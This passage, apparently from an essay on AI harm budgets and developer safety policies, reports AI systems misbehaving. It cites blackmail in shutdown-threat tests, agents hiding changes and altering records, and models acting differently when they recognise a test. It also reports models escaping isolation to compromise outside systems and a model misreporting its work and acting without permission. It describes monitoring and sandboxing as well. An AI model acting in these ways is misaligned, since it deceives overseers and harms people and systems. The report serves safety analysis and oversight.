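The model sent the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The fourth cyber incident happened in January, and Anthropic discovered it in August while collecting records for METR, which is investigating all four.

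Delays in finding failures make recent models look safer than they are. Suppose every model causes 12 serious failures per quarter, of which the developer finds four in the same quarter and eight in the next. At the end of every quarter, the records show a two-thirds fall, from 12 failures in the previous quarter to four in the latest, even though the actual number has not changed. A fair comparison counts only the failures found within the same length of time after each model's release.

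### Models that recognise tests

Once a test becomes well known, a developer can train its models to pass it. The Jerusalem Post reports that in 2025, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail and similar misconduct in up to 96% of runs of some test scenarios that threatened its continued operation. Anthropic has since made substantial progress on that test. But researchers writing on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog tested agents in new scenarios and again found them acting against their users' instructions, for example by altering records or hiding a change to a program. A score near zero on the old test therefore shows that Anthropic dealt with blackmail in those scenarios, but it is much weaker evidence that misaligned actions are rare in general.

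A model may also behave differently because it notices it is being tested. Anthropic looks for this by examining a model's internal activity during the automated audit. In 43% of sessions with Mythos 5.2, released in November, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The share was 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) says the company gives little or no indication of how much this changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

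If models always behave well when they recognise a test, the distortion in measured failure rates could be modest. Suppose an older and a newer model would each misbehave in 1% of sessions if they never suspected a test. If the older model recognises 32% of sessions as tests and the newer one recognises 43%, their measured failure rates would be 0.68% and 0.57%. The newer model's rate would be 16% lower, although it is no safer. The distortion is far worse if a model recognises exactly those scenarios in which it would otherwise misbehave, because its measured failure rate would then be zero. This is a realistic worry because scenarios that offer a model an unusual chance to do harm are also the most likely to look staged.

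Anthropic has some evidence that awareness of being tested had a limited effect on Mythos 5's behaviour. When researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it less aware of being tested, its behaviour did not change dramatically. Such awareness can also make behaviour worse. In the cyber exercise, models may have done harm partly because they thought they were in a simulation. In that case a test would overstate how often they misbehave in real use, unless they also mistake real systems for simulated ones, as Mythos 5 claimed it did when it published its package on PyPI.

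## What can be done if the failure rate does not fall fast enough?

A developer whose model fails too often for its harm budget can make failures rarer, let fewer people use the model, limit the damage each failure can do, or withhold the model until it is reliable enough.

Suppose an agent handles 100 million tasks a month, fails once per million tasks and does $10,000 of harm per failure. The harm totals $1 million a month, which is exactly the harm budget. Use then doubles, and the developer has a new version that fails half as often but does three times as much harm per failure. If everyone switches to it, harm rises to $3 million a month. To stay within the budget, the new version could fail only once per 6 million tasks, a third of its actual rate.

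| What the developer does | Tasks per month | Failure rate | Harm per failure | Harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the new version to everyone | 200 million | 1 in 2 million | $30,000 | $3 million |
| Adds a safeguard that stops two-thirds of failures | 200 million | 1 in 6 million | $30,000 | $1 million |
| Limits access to a third of the tasks | 67 million | 1 in 2 million | $30,000 | $1 million |
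| Makes the most damaging actions reversible | 200 million | 1 in 2 million | $10,000 | $1 million |
| Delays the release and keeps the old version running | 200 million | 1 in 1 million | $10,000 | $2 million |

### Making failures rarer

The table covers failures of the whole product, so a safeguard lowers p. An analyst who counts only the model's own failures should include the safeguard's effect in s instead of p, to avoid counting it twice.

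Safeguards also block legitimate work. If this one wrongly stops one task in 200, it blocks a million legitimate tasks a month to prevent 67 failures and $2 million of harm. The safeguard is worth having only if a wrongly blocked task costs the user less than $2 on average.

The classifiers that separate Fable from Mythos make false alarms less harmful to users, because they pass suspicious cyber requests to an older model instead of blocking them. A user whose request is wrongly flagged gets a somewhat worse answer rather than none. However, the older model is more vulnerable to prompt injection.

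Monitoring is expensive too. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a system in which small detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system alerts staff, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. If each task in the example used ten cents of computing, monitoring all 200 million would cost $4 million a month, more than the harm it could prevent. Monitoring makes more sense for work where a single failure could do great harm.

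### Letting fewer people use the model

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a small group of organisations because it considered the model riskier than earlier, less capable ones. Limited access works best against misuse. If all the attackers are among the excluded users, excluding two-thirds of the tasks removes all the attacks. Limiting access works less well against ordinary mistakes, because excluded customers may keep using the old version. In the example, their 133 million tasks would add $1.3 million of harm a month and put the developer over budget again. The main drawback is that everyone outside the group loses the benefits, including people who would have used the model to defend their own networks.

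A developer can also keep a model to itself, as Anthropic has done with Model 2. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models that it doesn't intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them, so it did not necessarily give up a release for the sake of safety. Its staff use the model heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

Internal use reduces N but can raise s, because a developer's own agents may have access to its code, its training data and later models. If a model handled 1 million tasks inside the company instead of 200 million outside, but each failure did 200 times as much harm, the expected harm would be the same.

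The harm can also reach outsiders. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, models with reduced safeguards broke out of their isolation during the company's internal cybersecurity tests in the summer of 2026. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, which nobody had told them to target.

### Limiting the damage

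In the example, suppose one failure in 100 is irreversible and costs $2 million, while the others cost $10,000 each. The average cost per failure is then about $30,000. If the developer makes the irreversible actions reversible, for example by keeping deleted files for a week, the average falls to $10,000 and the agent is back within budget.

A person can approve or reject an action that can't be undone before the AI system takes it. If one task in 100 includes such an action, people have to review 2 million of them a month. At a minute each and $30 an hour, this costs $1 million a month, half the cost of the harm it could prevent. But only one of those 2 million requests is a failure, and reviewers who almost never see one will probably stop reading carefully.

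After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI restricted what its models could reach. It now runs untrusted code in stronger sandboxes, grants fewer standing privileges, and designs its networks so that one compromised workload doesn't by itself give access to the internet. OpenAI says these changes brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August many workloads were still on hold until staff could move them to the new environments.

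### Waiting

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model was better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more likely to proceed without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

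Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and "avoiding laziness", according to Egypt Independent's *‘Didn’t quite meet the bar’* (2026). GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessor. Training that makes a model less likely to give up may also make it less likely to stop at a restriction.

OpenAI hasn't said what score would have been good enough. A rule that each model must be at least as reliable as its predecessor would have stopped this release, but it would not keep total harm constant as use and severity grow.

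Waiting helps only if the failure rate falls faster than the required rate does. In the example, the new version has to become three times as reliable. If its failure rate halves every six months, this takes nine and a half months, or almost 14 if use meanwhile doubles every 20 months. The old version stays in service throughout, and its harm is already twice the budget. A delay prevents a further increase, but the developer needs another measure to get back within budget. OpenAI's delay was much shorter, since it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

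### Do company rules tighten with capability?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for example by enabling an expert to develop a new biological weapon. OpenAI must have safeguards in place before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical model. It is supposed to halt further development until it has specified safeguards good enough for a Critical model.

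The requirements therefore tighten in steps, and a developer may need the next step quickly. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* reports that the company's models improved from 27% to 76% on a type of hacking challenge between August and November 2025. From then on, OpenAI planned as though each new model could reach High.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, then an upcoming model. It paused work on Astra that fell short of new security requirements and continued other work on the model under closer monitoring. It also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. The monitoring rules now depend on capability. For models at the level of GPT-5.6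 Sol, they cover training and evaluations that involve tools, but for Astra they cover all use with tools. Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, told reporters that requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI is also rewriting the framework.

However, the capability thresholds do not set a maximum failure rate. The safeguards have to "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and OpenAI's leadership decides whether they do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, criticizes the lack of a stated level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

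The thresholds don't depend on use either, so a model that reaches High faces the same threshold whether it has a million users or a billion. The closest OpenAI comes to adjusting for use is to require safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale" internal use of a model with High cyber capability, but OpenAI doesn't define "large-scale".

*OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported in 2025 that OpenAI may relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This has some logic, because a refusal prevents less harm if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But if the whole industry shares a limit on total harm, the other developer's system has used up part of it, which is a reason for everyone else to be stricter.

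In May 2026 OpenAI published a second set of rules, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to show how it complies with new laws in California and the EU. The framework defines systemic risk to include the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The threshold for "severe harm" in the Preparedness Framework is far higher, at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

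A threshold for a single incident leaves out harm that builds up from many small failures. A thousand separate accidents that each killed one person would not reach it, although together they would kill 20 times as many people as an incident that just reached it. Leaving out this harm is reasonable for a law aimed at catastrophes. But growing use multiplies small failures too, so a developer needs a separate budget for them.

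The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which this second framework is partly meant to satisfy, also sets no numerical failure rate. It leaves developers to define their own risk tiers and to justify which risks they accept. OpenAI does this with tests, safety margins and a "holistic judgment" of the evidence. It considers the probability and scale of harm but publishes no formula that tightens the limit as use grows. It does commit to caution under uncertainty, and may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out, as it did with Astra.

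Anthropic's counterpart is its Responsible Scaling Policy. In February 2026 the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic unsafe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting development as one of those elements. Anthropic still publishes risk reports, but it rates its overall risk in words such as "very low" and "low", so a reader can't tell how many failures it would accept.

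OpenAI has begun to move towards the methods of older industries. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for success. OpenAI acknowledged that it would be hard to make these arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. It also started publishing individual cases of misalignment, beginning with six in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, but neither measure yet gives a failure rate.

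### Proposals to slow development

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower growth in AI capabilities. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough and that prevention needed time to keep up.

Slower capability growth could make the required failure rate fall much more slowly. If severity grows as fast as the length of cyber tasks, halving its growth rate would make the required rate halve every 6.4 months instead of every 3.8. But capability progress also makes agents more reliable. METR's results imply that failure rates on short software tasks halve roughly every four to six months, and if capability grew half as fast, each halving might take eight to thirteen months. Slower development would therefore help little with ordinary mistakes. It would help more with jailbreaks and misaligned actions,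 provided that developers kept working on safeguards and security at full speed.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, turned the idea into principles for legislation. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators with the same kind of access as employees, a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier. Amodei's essay suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If failure rates halve every six months, they would fall by 20–29% during that wait, which would offset a modest rise in severity but not a tripling.

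On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers could raise a limit as safety methods improve, but would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before going past it. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Limits that can be raised may still restrain developers, but only after someone has set them.

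OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, expects further transformative capabilities when the logarithm of this score reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that the score per token isn't comparable between companies, because Anthropic's models split text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total error of 91 on the logarithmic scale. If one splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 150, they score 0.70 and 0.61 per token, and only the second appears to have fallen below Pachocki's range. Developers could fix this by measuring per character. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised the more basic objection in December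 that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

Even if capability could be measured perfectly, a limit on it would restrain only the severity of failures. A model just below the limit could still cause ten times as much harm if ten times as many people used it, so the safeguards that developers have to demonstrate would need to account for how widely the model is used.

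Some critics object to who is making the proposals. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit itself. Whether the rules would favour the largest companies depends on their design. A fixed cost, such as a team of resident evaluators, burdens small developers most. Monitoring that needs 20% as much computing as the work it covers is proportionate to a developer's size, and a speed limit that applies only to the most capable models would give other developers time to catch up. A government could also make the decision instead of the companies.

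A pacing agreement would need to cover training, testing and internal use as well as public release, because rules that apply only to releases would not address the risks of internal use. OpenAI says that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with capability. It used to apply its closest monitoring only to the internal work it considered most dangerous, but extended that monitoring after the Hugging Face incident.

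Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that society's resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks. Better backups and faster repairs reduce the harm from each failure without relying on the AI company. They help whichever model the attackers use, including models that anyone can download and run without safeguards, and models from companies that never join a pacing agreement. But hospitals can't replace old software in 90 days, so slower development and resilience may work best together. Resilience also has limits, because backups can restore a hospital's records but no repair can reverse deaths in a pandemic.
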